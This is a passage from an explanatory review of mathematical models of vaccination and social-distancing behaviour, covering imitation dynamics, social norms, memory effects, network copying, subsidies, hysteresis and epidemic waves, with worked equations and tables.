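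Some details do favour the imitation model. Pertussis coverage rose a little after each of two outbreaks in the 1980s, and the model reproduces these surges, though it makes them too large and places the first a year early. A smooth risk curve alone could not produce them. When Bauch and Bhattacharyya fitted the model to randomly generated series instead of the MMR data, the fits were worse, so the model can't match just any pattern.

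The fitted size of the scares is less reliable. The model estimates that perceived risk initially jumped 27-fold for pertussis (95% confidence interval 19 to 35) and about fourfold for MMR. These estimates partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. If the epidemic equations produce too many cases, a higher perceived vaccine risk offsets the effect on coverage, and the model did overestimate the first pertussis peak.

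### Forecasting a scare

Bauch and Bhattacharyya also fitted the model to the early years of each scare and used it to forecast the rest. For pertussis, forecasts based on data up to 1977 were wrong and widely scattered. After they added the data for 1978, when a large outbreak occurred, the model forecast coverage and cases fairly well up to 1988, even though nobody in 1978 could have been sure that coverage had reached its lowest point.

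For the MMR scare, the model's forecasts became useful only with data up to 2005, when coverage was already clearly recovering, and they extended only to 2009. Bauch later wrote that the model had shown no predictive power for this scare. One likely reason is that measles cases were few and irregular until 2008, while the equations assume steady chains of infection. The forecasts also depend on the weight given to coverage relative to cases when fitting the model, and choosing this weight well requires several years of data. The model can't forecast the start of a scare, which depends on events such as the publication of an alarming study.

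The forecasts succeeded for only one of the two scares, and Bauch and Bhattacharyya already knew the outcomes when they made the forecasts, so this is weak evidence. Still, the 1978 result suggests that a population's response to its first large outbreak provides much of the information needed to predict what it will do next.

### Social pressure

Oraby and colleagues start by noting that models like Bauch's imply voluntary vaccination can't eliminate a disease, but several European countries with voluntary policies have kept polio out for decades. In most countries and most years, parents vaccinate even though they almost never see the disease.

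Their explanation is injunctive norms, meaning beliefs about what a good parent ought to do. Each strategy earns a bonus in proportion to the number of people who use it. In the notation used here,

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)(-1 + ωI + d(2x - 1))

where d is the strength of social pressure relative to the perceived vaccine risk. The new term is positive when most parents vaccinate and negative when most refuse.

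With full coverage and no disease, the bracket is -1 + d. If d is above 1, a lone refuser does worse than everyone else and is not imitated, so full coverage is stable and the disease stays absent. Pressure can also sustain refusal. If nobody vaccinates, prevalence is at its pre-vaccine level, so ωI is 3.25 in the example and the bracket is 3.25 - 1 - d. When d is above 2.25, a lone vaccinator does worse, and universal refusal is stable even though the disease is always present.

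| Social pressure d | Stable equilibria in the example (R0 = 10, ω = 3,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Partial coverage, from 62% at d = 0 to 78% at d = 1, if copying is slow enough |
| 1 to 1.25 | Full coverage, or partial coverage between 78% and 90% if copying is slow enough |
| 1.25 to 2.25 | Full coverage only |
| Above 2.25 | Full coverage or no vaccination |

In the second and fourth rows, the outcome depends on where the population starts, which mathematicians call bistability.

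Oraby and colleagues fitted the model to British pertussis data from 1967 to 2010. Without social norms, the model fits the years of the vaccine scare fairly well, but it underestimates coverage after 1990 and produces a large epidemic after 2000 that never happened. With norms, it fits both periods well, and the AICc improves from -144 to -160, a difference statisticians usually consider decisive. The estimated parameter values lie in the region where full coverage is the only stable equilibrium. In the fitted model, the scare still lowers coverage in 2010, decades after perceived risk has returned to normal.

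The comparison shows that something kept parents vaccinating when cases were rare, but not that it was social pressure. The only alternative was a model without social pressure, and trust in doctors or habit could have had the same effect on coverage.

Norms also affect how coverage responds to a vaccine scare. If perceived risk rises to c, full coverage becomes unstable once c exceeds d. If d = 2 and the scare lasts long enough for vaccination to almost disappear, coverage starts to recover once c falls below 3.25 - 2 = 1.25. With d = 2.5, c would have to fall below 0.75, so parents would have to consider the vaccine safer than they did before the scare. Oraby and colleagues simulated a similar case, with norms twice as strong as the baseline vaccine risk. Coverage recovered from a fivefold jump in perceived risk, but a tenfold jump drove it to zero, where it stayed. They note that no country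 has experienced such a collapse, though some small, close-knit religious communities refuse vaccines despite repeated outbreaks.

Bauch describes an attempt to study this kind of tipping point using tweets about the MMR vaccine from around the time of the 2014-15 measles outbreak in California. A machine-learning program sorted the tweets into pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine and other, and the number of pro-vaccine tweets stood in for x. Such data are plentiful, but people who post about vaccines may be quite unlike the average parent.

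Oraby and Bauch later extended the norms model in *Bounded rationality alters the dynamics of paediatric immunization acceptance*. They let vaccinators and refusers exert different amounts of pressure and added prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice in which people tend to overweight small probabilities. According to *Statistical physics of vaccination*, eliminating the disease is harder in the extended model because distorted risk perception can cancel the benefit of pressure from vaccinators. Coverage can even oscillate around full vaccination.

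### Campaigns and committed parents

In Bauch's model, parents learn only from each other. Health authorities also inform them, and *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome* adds this as a second way of changing one's mind. Refusing parents become vaccinators at a constant rate, whomever they meet. Adding such a term to the equation used here gives

dx/dt = κ(1 - x)(x(-1 + ωI) + ψ)

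where κψ is the rate at which campaigns persuade refusers. Without disease, coverage settles at ψ, or at 100% if ψ is 1 or more. A campaign therefore eliminates the disease in the example if ψ is at least 0.9. With κ = 0.089, this means persuading 8% of the refusing parents every year. Half that effort raises coverage from 62% to 78%. If parents copy each other twice as fast, the campaign must also work twice as fast, because refusal spreads more quickly once the disease is rare.

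Campaigns also weaken the cycles. *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome* calibrates its model to measles vaccination in Italy, where uptake rose quickly after a large public effort. The model with campaigns explains this increase much better than imitation alone. However, the calibration is rough, and imitation alone is a weak comparison because under it parents have little reason to vaccinate more as measles becomes rarer.

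In Bauch's equations, parents who always vaccinate don't raise total coverage until they alone exceed the equilibrium level, which is 62% in the example. Below that level, each one replaces a parent who would otherwise have decided to vaccinate, because the equilibrium prevalence is 1/ω whoever vaccinates. Committed people have a larger effect in the model by Chang and colleagues, where people commute between suburbs, copy those they meet there, and can get vaccinated at any age. In that model, committed people lower R0 and delay the epidemic, which matters during an outbreak even if it doesn't change the long-run equilibrium.

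Chang and colleagues also ran their model on a commuting network for Greater Sydney built from the 2016 census. Residents of well-connected suburbs were more likely to get vaccinated. More travel moved the population towards the partial equilibrium if people responded to prevalence. Otherwise, people mostly stayed unvaccinated.

Attitudes may also differ from the start. Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*, divide people into those averse to vaccines and those neutral about them. These beliefs may stay fixed or change along with behaviour. In *Beyond Rational Decision-Making*, sceptical and pro-vaccine opinions spread through the population. Voluntary vaccination did not reach herd immunity in that model under any parameters tried. For very contagious diseases, nearly everybody favours vaccination, but the infection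 still spreads too fast. Cycles appear at intermediate values of R0. They don't require conformism, or following the majority, but conformism delays the response of behaviour to changes in the disease.

### Memory and delay

Parents react to more than current cases of a disease. They may remember an outbreak or a report of side effects for years, and they may take time to act. How these delays affect vaccination coverage depends on what parents remember and how their opinions turn into behaviour.

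Suppose parents in Bauch's model judge the risk of infection by a weighted average of past prevalence that gives older values gradually less weight, with a mean age of one year. Repeating the stability calculation for the example shows that cycles now start when κ exceeds 0.15, compared with 0.09 without memory, so memory makes the equilibrium more stable here. Without memory, coverage peaks exactly when susceptible children are fewest, which amplifies the swings. Memory delays this peak and makes it smaller.

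In some models without copying, coverage depends directly on the prevalence that parents remember. Memory has the opposite effect in these models, because it delays parents' response and can thereby start the cycles. If parents responded immediately to current prevalence, the partial equilibrium would always be stable.

*Statistical physics of vaccination* gives a measles-like example of such a model, with an R0 of 15 and an average memory of four months. At least 75% of parents always vaccinate, and up to 99% do so when they perceive a high risk. In the long run, an epidemic occurs about every 12 years. Coverage averages less than 80%. It reaches 96% after outbreaks, above the 93% threshold, but too late and too briefly to eliminate the disease.

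Kyrychko and Blyuss (2023), in *Vaccination games and imitation dynamics with memory*, study parents who remember past side effects of the vaccine. They find that whether the disease settles at a steady level or cycles depends on both the average length of this memory and its distribution, such as whether most parents forget after about the same time or some forget quickly while others remember for years. When cycles occur, the distribution also affects their size and length. With public information campaigns, the disease can stay at a steady level even when memories are longer.

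Bauch and Bhattacharyya needed a delay to fit the MMR data. Their best estimate was that coverage responded to measles cases after 1.2 years (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.8 years). Without the delay, the small rises in coverage did not line up with the outbreaks. They intended it as a simple way to represent parents who postpone the vaccine instead of refusing it.

An earlier model by the same two researchers, described in *Statistical physics of vaccination*, lets parents vaccinate at birth, postpone until age four or never vaccinate. Postponing risks infection before age four, but the child needs the vaccine only if they haven't caught the disease by then. When cases are common, parents vaccinate at birth. As cases decline, they start postponing, which lets the infection return among the youngest children. Vaccination at birth often rises as vaccination at age four falls, and vice versa.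 The option to postpone makes the system more stable than Bauch's original model, but it doesn't lead to elimination of the disease.

Immunity that wears off adds another delay. Doutor and colleagues extend the imitation model to vaccines and infections that give only partial or temporary protection. When protection is strong or long-lasting and copying is fast, their model produces cycles and, for some parameters, chaos. Their main results are theoretical and assume that an infection lasts a year on average, far longer than measles or whooping cough. When immunity is short-lived and parents see large drawbacks to the vaccine, the cycles disappear and people quickly stop vaccinating.

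## Seasonal vaccination and copying from outcomes

Flu vaccines protect for about one season, so people face the same choice every year and can judge their last decision by how the winter went. In most models of seasonal vaccination, people compare their own outcome in the last epidemic with someone else's, whereas parents in the childhood vaccination models react to the current number of cases. People in the seasonal models therefore copy from realised payoffs, which, as shown earlier, can lead a population to the worse option.

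### A choice before each epidemic

Most later work follows the model in *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks* (Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2011). Each year, people first decide whether to vaccinate. An epidemic then runs until nobody is infectious, and it reaches only the unvaccinated because the vaccine always works for that season. A vaccinated person has a payoff of -c, where c is the cost of the vaccine (side effects, money, time) relative to the cost of an infection. An unvaccinated person has a payoff of -1 if infected and 0 otherwise. Before the next season, everybody looks at one other person and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy them.

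Let w be the chance that an unvaccinated person catches the disease. When a vaccinated and an unvaccinated person compare results in a large, well-mixed population, the unvaccinated one is behind by 1 - c with probability w and ahead by c with probability 1 - w. Under the Fermi rule, the net movement towards the higher payoff is tanh(K × difference/2), so from one season to the next coverage changes by

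x(1 - x) [w tanh(K(1 - c)/2) - (1 - w) tanh(Kc/2)]

The first term counts people who fell ill and switch to the vaccine. The second counts vaccinated people who switch because somebody else skipped the vaccine and stayed healthy. Coverage stops changing when the two are equal:

w = tanh(Kc/2) / [tanh(Kc/2) + tanh(K(1 - c)/2)]

At the Nash equilibrium, vaccinating and refusing have the same average payoff, so w = c. The two conditions nearly agree when K is close to zero, because tanh is then nearly linear.

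Turning w into coverage takes one more relation. The infected share of the whole population is (1 - x)w, and each infected person makes R0 infectious contacts. An average person therefore receives R0(1 - x)w of them during the season and escapes them all with probability exp(-R0(1 - x)w), which gives

w = 1 - exp(-R0(1 - x)w), or x = 1 + ln(1 - w)/(R0 w)

The table uses an R0 of 2.5 and a vaccine that costs a fifth as much as an infection (c = 0.2).

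| | Infection risk if unvaccinated | Coverage | Infected share of the population | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd immunity | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Nash equilibrium | 20% | 55.4% | 8.9% | 0.20 |
| Copying, K = 1 | 20.8% | 55.2% | 9.3% | 0.20 |
| Copying, K = 5 | 32.4% | 51.7% | 15.7% | 0.26 |
| Copying, K = 10 | 43.2% | 47.6% | 22.7% | 0.32 |
| Copying, K without limit | 50% | 44.5% | 27.7% | 0.37 |

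Copying lowers coverage below the Nash level, and more so the more strongly people respond to payoffs.

Vaccination coverage settles quickly. Suppose K is 10 and 70% of the population vaccinate in the first year. There is no epidemic, so the unvaccinated all have higher payoffs than the vaccinated, and coverage falls to 54% in the second year. That winter 11% of the population catch the disease, which is too few to stop the decline, and coverage drops to 46%. After an epidemic that infects a quarter of the population, coverage rises to 47.6% and stays there. The long cycles of the childhood model do not appear, because everyone can reconsider every year and no immunity carries over between seasons.

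### Lucky refusers as role models

At the Nash equilibrium, four in five unvaccinated people stay healthy and end the season with a payoff 0.2 higher than the vaccinated, while the rest fall ill and end it 0.8 lower. Proportional copying would keep coverage constant here, as it did in the childhood example. Under the Fermi rule with K = 10, the net response is 0.76 to the small difference and 1.00 to the large one. The pull towards refusing is therefore 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, compared with 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 towards vaccinating. Refusal keeps spreading until 43% of refusers fall ill.

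When c is small and K is large, the resting infection risk is about Kc/2, so people who copy others behave like rational people who overestimate the vaccine's cost by a factor of K/2. *Vaccination dynamics of age-structured populations in higher-order social networks* (2024) shows analytically that, in a model with several groups, coverage is at the Nash level in the limit of weak selection and below it in the limit of strong selection and low cost.

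Harvard University's *Vaccine vacuum* (2010), written when the 2011 study first appeared online, reports that strong imitation can lead to up to 14% fewer vaccinations and an epidemic four times as large. The equations above give similar numbers. In the table, coverage at K = 10 is 14% lower than at the Nash equilibrium (47.6% against 55.4%). The epidemic grows about fourfold at a lower vaccination cost of c = 0.05, where the infected share rises from 2.1% to 8.8%. Harvard also reports that simulated people who ignored their friends' outcomes and kept to their own decision did better on average. In the table's K = 10 row, a person who always vaccinates has a cost of 0.2, while the average is 0.32.

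Copying lowers coverage below the Nash equilibrium only when the vaccine costs less than half as much as the disease. At c = 0.5, the payoff difference between vaccinated and infected people equals the difference between unvaccinated people who stay healthy and vaccinated people, and copying leads to the Nash equilibrium whatever K is. Above 0.5, the second difference is larger and the Fermi rule understates it, so coverage is higher than at the Nash equilibrium. With c = 0.7 and K = 10, coverage is 43%, against 31% at the Nash equilibrium. For flu, a cost well below one half seems more realistic.

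The model is hard to test against real coverage because, at an R0 of 2.5, it gives coverage between 44% and 59% for every K and every c between 0.05 and 0.5. About half of Americans got a flu shot each year in the mid-2010s, which is close to the table's figures but is little evidence about whether people copy. An R0 of 1.5 is also plausible for flu, and it would put even the herd immunity threshold at 33%, well below actual US coverage.

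People may also learn from their own experience. *Game theoretic modelling of infectious disease dynamics and intervention methods* (2019) describes models in which nobody communicates and each person adjusts their chance of vaccinating according to past seasons. One parameter sets how long they remember and another how fast they adapt. Staying well without the vaccine would lead someone to the same conclusion whether it happened to them or to a neighbour, so a survey finding that such outcomes influence people cannot show whether they are imitating others or learning from their own experience.

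Some evidence suggests that perceived risk matters. *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* cites a meta-analysis of more than 15,000 people in which vaccine uptake correlated with the perceived likelihood of infection (0.26) and the perceived severity of the disease (0.16). These correlations leave most of the variation between people unexplained.

### Open-minded copiers

Almost every seasonal model uses the Fermi rule, and the fall below the Nash level depends on its exact shape. Suppose the chance of copying is

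1 / (α + exp(-K(F_j - F_i)))

With α = 1 this is the Fermi rule. For larger α, the formula describes people who seldom compare themselves with anyone (once in α occasions) but, when they do, usually copy the other person unless that person did much worse. At α = 100 and K = 10, someone who makes a comparison has a 99% chance of copying a person who did equally well and about a 93% chance of copying one who did worse by 0.2.

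This reverses the bias. A vaccinated person almost always switches after meeting someone who refused vaccination and stayed healthy, but a healthy refuser who meets a vaccinated person switches nearly as often, so the two flows largely cancel. Hardly anybody copies a refuser who fell ill. Rare infections therefore influence choices much more than the small advantage of staying healthy without the vaccine.

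| α (K = 10, c = 0.2, R0 = 2.5) | Infection risk if unvaccinated, at rest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 58.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 59.8% |

Coverage passes the Nash level when α is about 22 and can come arbitrarily close to herd immunity. If people compare less often, coverage only changes more slowly, because switching slows equally in both directions.

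So the claim that imitation makes the vaccination problem worse depends on how people weigh small, frequent gains against rare, large losses. Little evidence supports a value of α as high as 22. In the German grid experiment described earlier, the curve that Traulsen and his co-authors fitted to cooperators corresponds to an α of about 1.1, with a margin of error that includes 1. The curve for defectors corresponds to about 0.45, which means they were reluctant to switch. However, those students were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma for cents, with no risk of illness.

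### Copying and catching the disease on a network

People catch flu from those around them and probably hear about it from much the same people. When Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues placed their population on a network, vaccination coverage was high over a range of low vaccine costs but fell sharply once the cost passed a critical value. *Statistical physics of vaccination* calls this a "double-edged sword".

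Fewer people need to be vaccinated when infection spreads only between neighbours. On a large square grid where every case infects all its unvaccinated neighbours, vaccinating about 41% of people at random is enough to confine each outbreak to a small patch. In a well-mixed population where each case infects four others, the threshold is 75%. The grid's lower threshold depends on vaccinated people being scattered, but copying neighbours clusters them, so many of them protect people who are already immune.

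Such clustering can allow an epidemic even when coverage is at the herd immunity threshold. With an R0 of 2.5, that threshold is 60%, and at that coverage one case in a mixed population infects one other. If refusers cluster so that 60% of their contacts are also refusers, instead of 40%, one case among them infects 1.5 others. An epidemic then infects 58% of the refusers, or 23% of the whole population.

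Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, measured this effect in simulations of 5,000 people. They used three networks: one modelled on contact patterns in Vancouver, a random one with the same average number of contacts, and one in which a few hubs have very many contacts. They set the transmission rate so that about 90% of each population would catch the disease without vaccination. Some people imitated a random neighbour by the Fermi rule, and the others chose whichever option seemed better for them. Once choices had settled, they started an epidemic with ten cases.

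When the vaccine was cheap, imitation raised coverage, in some cases to nearly everyone. Most people who calculated for themselves vaccinated, so imitators usually had a vaccinated role model. The effect was strongest in the network with hubs. Hubs had the most reason to vaccinate because they had many chances of infection, and their less exposed contacts copied them. The extra coverage made the hubs feel safer, and at some vaccine costs enough of them stopped vaccinating to lower overall coverage. When the vaccine was expensive, imitation lowered coverage.

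But imitation never made the epidemic smaller, even where it raised coverage. At intermediate costs it made the epidemic larger, because refusers had more contact with one another, and the increase was greatest when coverage was close to the herd immunity threshold. A health authority that used a well-mixed model to calculate its target coverage would set the target too low for a population like this.

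When people respond more strongly to payoffs, coverage moves away from the Nash level in the 2011 model. In the 2012 model, it moved towards the level that payoff maximisers would choose when Ndeffo Mbah and colleagues tripled the responsiveness, from 5 to 15. The results seem to differ because people compare different things. In the 2012 model, imitators estimate their infection risk from the number of unvaccinated neighbours, without seeing outcomes, and compare that expected payoff with the cost of the vaccine, so a sharper comparison leads to better decisions. In the 2011 model, they compare actual outcomes, so a sharper comparison gives luck more influence over their choices.

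Both studies find that hubs vaccinate more, and Harvard University quotes Rosenbloom as saying that self-interest is enough to explain it. A calculation in *Statistical physics of vaccination* shows why. If each infected neighbour passes on the disease with probability 0.2 and the cost of vaccination is 0.7 times that of infection, vaccinating is worthwhile only for someone with at least six infected neighbours. People with fewer than six contacts can never reach that number. But hubs can also spread refusal. In simulations on networks with hubs, when some people were committed to refusing, committed vaccinators did not prevent epidemics at low and intermediate vaccination costs, mainly because the hubs refused.

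Most of these models assume that the people someone copies are the same people who can infect them. *Evolutionary vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* (2026) separates the two, giving its simulated people one network of physical contacts and another of social groups. Before each season, each person picks one of their groups at random and imitates within it.

### Free vaccines for some or a discount for all

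Which subsidy works better also depends on whether people copy others or calculate for themselves. *Statistical physics of vaccination* compares two ways of spending the same budget. One pays the full cost of vaccination for a limited number of people, who then vaccinate every year. The other gives everyone who vaccinates the same partial discount.

When people copy each other, giving some of them free vaccines leads to higher coverage than discounts do. Recipients pay nothing and stay healthy, so they do as well as unvaccinated people who avoid infection, and they always remain examples for others to copy. On a grid, clusters of vaccinated people grow around them. The effect is smaller in a well-mixed population. With K = 10, c = 0.2 and an R0 of 2.5, the review's equations give a coverage of 50.1% if a tenth of the population get free vaccines, 49.0% if the same money goes on discounts,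 and 47.6% with no subsidy.

If people weigh their own costs and risks without looking at others, the order reverses and the discount works better. People who get free vaccines lower everyone else's risk of infection, which gives the others less reason to pay, whereas a discount gives every undecided person a reason to vaccinate. An authority would need to know how people decide before choosing between the two policies, and the laboratory experiments described earlier suggest a mixture of copying and other motives.

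### Vaccines that only partly work

Flu vaccines often fail to prevent infection. Fu, Zhuo and Chen extend the two-stage model to a vaccine that lowers the infection rate by a fraction ε, its effectiveness. The model now has four outcomes, because a vaccinated person can also fall ill, which gives the lowest payoff, -1 - c. Copying works as before, with one comparison term for each pairing of a vaccinated and an unvaccinated outcome.

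A weak vaccine can change the game from coexistence to coordination. With a perfect vaccine, each additional vaccinated person makes the vaccine less useful to everyone else. The table shows the results for a vaccine that is 40% effective and an R0 of 2.5.

| | If nobody vaccinates | If everybody else vaccinates |
|---|---|---|
| Infection risk without the vaccine | 89% | 77% |
| Infection risk with the vaccine | 74% | 58% |
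| Reduction from vaccinating | 15 points | 18 points |

In a severe epidemic, most vaccinated people still fall ill because they meet so many infected people. When others vaccinate, the epidemic is milder and the vaccine's partial protection is more likely to prevent illness, so vaccinating becomes more worthwhile.

Solving the equation of Fu, Zhuo and Chen for this case with K = 1 gives two thresholds for the perceived cost c. Vaccination spreads from any starting point if c is below about 0.153 and disappears if c is above about 0.188. Between the two, both full coverage and no coverage are stable, and the population stays at whichever it is near. If c rises slowly from 0.1, everybody goes on vaccinating until it passes 0.188, and then coverage collapses. Coverage does not recover if c falls back to 0.18 or 0.16. It recovers only when c is below 0.153, and only if some people still vaccinate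 for others to copy.

This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis. A drop in effectiveness has the same effect as a rise in cost, and the vaccine must then become more effective than it was before the collapse to win people back. Fu, Zhuo and Chen confirmed both hysteresis loops in simulations of 1,000 people, though chance shifted the collapse somewhat from the values in the equations.

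The whooping cough scare in England and Wales has been cited as an example of hysteresis because vaccine coverage took until 1992 to climb back to 91%. This is weak evidence, however, since slow copying or lasting fear would also delay recovery. Hysteresis requires that coverage stay low even after the perceived cost of vaccination returns to a level at which coverage was once high, and nobody measured that perceived cost.

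The population is much more fragile on a grid. Fu, Zhuo and Chen simulated 2,500 people with four neighbours each and a vaccine that was 80% effective. The population jumped between everybody and nobody vaccinating, and the outcome already depended on its history at a vaccination cost of only 0.015. Setting K = 1 probably causes part of this sensitivity. At c = 0.01, a vaccinated person who meets a healthy refuser copies them with probability 0.5025, so people copy their neighbours almost at random, and large uniform patches form whatever the payoffs.

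### A few people with fixed beliefs

The same simulations show how much a small minority can matter. Fu, Zhuo and Chen made 50 of the 2,500 people, or 2%, averse to vaccines. These people see an additional cost of 0.1 in vaccinating, about ten times the cost that others see. They can still choose to vaccinate, but their belief about the cost never changes. The researchers were guided by a Pew survey in which 7% of respondents rated the health benefits of the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine as low, and they deliberately chose a smaller share.

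With these 50 people on the grid, coverage collapsed at less than half the vaccine cost that it had withstood without them. At a cost of 0.01, the minority raises the average perceived cost only to 0.012, so the rise in the average explains little of the change. Refusal spreads from the averse people to neighbours who have nothing against the vaccine. Averse people sometimes copy a vaccinated neighbour too, but they soon go back to refusing.

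Aversion does much less harm when it spreads by copying. In another version, half the population starts out averse, and people copy a neighbour's belief along with the neighbour's choice. Coverage is then only slightly more fragile than without such beliefs, and averse people never exceed about 6% of the population. Among the unvaccinated, averse and non-averse people get the same payoff. Among the vaccinated, averse people see themselves as worse off, so others seldom copy them. Averse people who vaccinate therefore almost disappear, and aversion survives only among those who refuse.

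In this model, people drop an averse belief because a neighbour with another belief did better. *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* instead assumes that people interpret the same information to suit their existing opinion, with sceptics giving more weight to side effects and supporters more weight to the disease. Such people would abandon a mistaken belief less easily, so the 2% with fixed beliefs may be more realistic than the half whose beliefs can change.

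### Following the majority, and new strains

Under the Fermi rule, a person compares her payoff with that of one other person, but people may be reluctant to act against most of those they know. One extension in *Statistical physics of vaccination* multiplies the chance of copying by the share of neighbours who use the other strategy, raised to a power that measures peer pressure. A person whose neighbours mostly use her own strategy then rarely switches, whatever the payoffs.

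In a well-mixed population with K = 1, an R0 of 2.5, a power of 1 and 50% initial coverage, everyone ends up vaccinated if c is below about 0.37, and nobody does if it is above. At c = 0.2, the tipping point is about 42% coverage. Peer pressure can thus sustain full coverage, as social norms do in the childhood models, because people ignore those who refused the vaccine and escaped infection when they are too few to copy. Above the critical cost, the same pressure removes the vaccinated minority that would otherwise remain. The review reports this pattern on all the networks studied.

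*Modeling Epidemic Dynamics of Mutant Strains with Evolutionary Game-based Vaccination Behavior* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines conformity in vaccination decisions with a mutating virus. People infected with the original strain can develop a mutant one and pass it on, vaccinated people catch either strain less often, and recovered people gradually lose their immunity. People can get vaccinated at any time during the epidemic, taking into account their neighbours' choices, the number of infections with each strain, the mutation rate and the share of the population already vaccinated.

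In their simulations, stronger conformity and a higher perceived risk both raised vaccination and reduced transmission, and uptake responded most to the vaccine's cost, its efficacy and the perceived risk of side effects. The conformity result follows almost directly from the model's design. The conformity term raises the payoff of vaccinating and lowers the payoff of refusing in proportion to the number of vaccinated people, but the model has no matching term for the number of refusers. Raising the coefficient can therefore only favour vaccination, whereas in the peer-pressure model a majority of refusers can also lead others to refuse.

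The model of Zhang and colleagues departs from imitation in a second way. Its Fermi rule compares the payoffs a person would get from each of the two options, so a person can start vaccinating without having met anyone who did. Vaccination can therefore return even after everyone has stopped.

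## Social distancing during an epidemic

Social distancing protects people only while they practice it, whereas a flu shot protects for a season and a childhood vaccine often for life. People can start or stop distancing at any time, and they lose income or company each day they do it. Because distancing slows transmission without giving immunity, an epidemic can return when people relax.

### The prevalence at which people are indifferent

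Let x be the share of susceptible people who distance, and assume that distancing protects them completely. A day of distancing costs c, measured in units of one infection. Someone who goes out catches the disease that day with a probability of about βI, where β is the transmission rate and I the prevalence. If people copy in proportion to the difference between these expected costs, x follows the same replicator equation as in Bauch's vaccination model:

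dS/dt = -β(1 - x)SI

dI/dt = β(1 - x)SI - γI

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x)(-1 + ωI)

Here 1/γ is the average length of an infection, κ is the imitation rate, and the responsiveness ω equals β/c. The equations omit births and deaths because they hardly matter over a few months.

People are indifferent between distancing and not distancing when prevalence I equals 1/ω = c/β, the cost of distancing divided by the risk per unit of prevalence. Above this level, distancing spreads and reduces infections, and below it people go out again and infections rise, so prevalence hovers around it.

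To hold it there, each case must infect exactly one other person, so R0 × S × (1 - x) = 1, or

x = 1 - 1/(R0 S)

As more people recover and become immune, S falls and fewer of the rest need to distance. The plateau ends when S reaches 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold.

### A worked epidemic

With an R0 of 2.5 and infections that last five days, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2 per day. If a day of distancing lowers a person's payoff by 1/200 as much as an infection does, ω is 100 and the indifference prevalence is 1%. If people adjust instantly, prevalence rises to 1% and stays there for 295 days. About 60% of susceptible people distance at the start of this plateau, 32% after 200 days and nobody at the end. In total, 68% of the population catch the disease. Without distancing, prevalence would peak at 23% and 89% would catch the disease.

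Copying takes time, however. The table shows the same epidemic with κ = 0.05 per day, starting with 0.1% infected and 10% distancing.

| Day | Infected | Share of susceptible people who distance | Still susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 22 | 9.4% | 53% | 77% |
| 37 | 1.0% | 94% | 72% |
| 102 | under 0.001% | 44% | 72% |
| 174 | 1.0% | 3% | 70% |
| 194 | 5.8% | 25% | 51% |
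| 212 | 1.0% | 72% | 44% |

Distancing reaches its highest and lowest points when prevalence crosses 1%, on days 37, 174 and 212. By day 37 nearly everyone is distancing, and they give it up so slowly that infections almost vanish before the next wave builds. A third wave peaks at about 0.2%, too low for distancing to spread again. The trough in infections around day 102 is partly an artefact of the model, because fewer than one person in 100,000 is infected at that point. In a small town the epidemic would probably end by chance, and a second wave would need a visitor to bring the disease back.

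Waves that stay close to the indifference level are shorter. If the susceptible share hardly changes, they last about 2π/√(γκx) days, which is 81 days when 60% of people distance and 26 days if people also copy ten times as fast. If the susceptible share were constant, the waves would repeat at the same size forever, but each wave reduces it, so they end.

This analysis assumes that people compare expected costs. At 1% prevalence, 199 of every 200 people who go out on a given day escape infection. If people instead compared single days' outcomes under the Fermi rule with K = 10, the formula from the seasonal vaccination model would give a balance at a daily infection risk of 2.4%, and prevalence would hover around 4.9% instead of 1%.

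### Slower reactions can mean fewer infections

Glaubitz and Fu (2020), in *Oscillatory dynamics in the dilemma of social distancing*, studied a version with the Fermi rule. Going out costs C_I, the cost of an infection, times the chance of catching the disease within one unit of time, and distancing costs C_D:

dx/dt = κ x(1 - x) tanh(K[C_I(1 - exp(-βI)) - C_D]/2)

People are indifferent between distancing and not distancing when prevalence is I = -(1/β) ln(1 - C_D/C_I), which is close to C_D/(βC_I) when C_D is much smaller than C_I. Prevalence oscillates around this level in shrinking waves until a peak no longer reaches it. Glaubitz and Fu call this an "oscillatory tragedy of the commons" because each person who stops distancing helps to start the next wave.

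One might expect cheaper distancing always to reduce infections, but it need not. In one of their examples R0 is 1.6 and an infection costs 200:

| Cost of distancing | Indifference prevalence | Days to herd immunity | Infected at that moment | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.1% | about 70 | 0.45% | 44.2% |
| 1.6 | 1.0% | about 90 | 0.35% | 43.9% |
| 1.4 | 0.9% | about 105 | 0.42% | 44.4% |

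The total number of people who catch the disease depends largely on how many are infected when the population reaches herd immunity. Lowering the cost from 1.8 to 1.6 makes the waves smaller. Lowering it further allows a third wave, which is still under way when the population reaches herd immunity. These differences are tiny compared with the 65% who would catch the disease without distancing.

Glaubitz and Fu also find that faster or sharper reactions tend to increase the total number of people infected. In the worked example, the total is 68% with instant adjustment because 1% of people are infected when the population reaches herd immunity. With slow copying, the population reaches herd immunity during the small third wave, and the total is 64%. But slow copying also leads to 9.4% of the population being ill at once, which would be much harder for hospitals to cope with than a long plateau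 at 1%.

### Masks, and giving up at high prevalence

Many people choose something between isolation and doing nothing. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, added face coverings, which cost less than distancing but only lower the infection rate, from β to β_F. Wearing one beats doing nothing when

exp(-β_F I) - exp(-βI) > C_F/C_I

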